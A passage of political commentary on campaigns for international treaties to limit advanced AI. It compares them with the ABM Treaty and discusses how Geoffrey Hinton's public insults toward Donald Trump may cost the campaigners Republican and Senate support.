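Rivalry with China makes it harder to win support for limits in Washington, where many officials fear that limits would help Beijing catch up. The ABM Treaty is evidence that rivals can still agree if each thinks the limit protects it. Hinton made a similar argument in Shanghai in July 2025, saying that no country wants AI to take over, so governments could cooperate on preventing it even while competing on everything else. However, this argument can only persuade leaders who believe in the danger, whereas Kosygin did not need an expert to tell him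 that nuclear missiles were dangerous. The superpowers could also check compliance by satellite, because missile defences needed enormous radars that took years to build.

Hinton has made it harder to persuade American conservatives. Constantin reports that in the Guardian interview of 13 October 2026 he called Donald Trump "a corrupt, senile felon". He also said the way Trump talks about superintelligence shows he understands "almost nothing" about AI. Hinton is well qualified to judge Trump's understanding of AI, but he has no special competence to diagnose senility. The interview appeared on the same day as the containment letter, whose other signers may have wanted Republican support for it.

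He may have thought he had nothing to lose, since Trump had dismissed the warnings as hoaxes a month earlier. But other Republicans' opinions matter too, because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. Floyd Zhang's experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden suggests that an insult to the president could lose Hinton some listeners. Such an insult might also make Republican senators less willing to attend a briefing like the one Bernie Sanders arranged in September.

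Presidents can also punish scientists who publicly oppose them. In 1973 Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee after some of its current and former members had spoken out against his plans for missile defences and a supersonic airliner. Hinton is not a presidential adviser, so Trump cannot dismiss him, but officials who share his concerns may find it safer not to mention him.

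The campaigners also have little influence over the companies. Paul Christiano has a formal say at OpenAI, but Hinton, Bengio and Russell have none at any frontier developer. Even the people who build the models seem to doubt that they can influence their employers. In July 2026 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help slow the industry down, whereas Google's employees had complained about Maven to Google itself in 2018.
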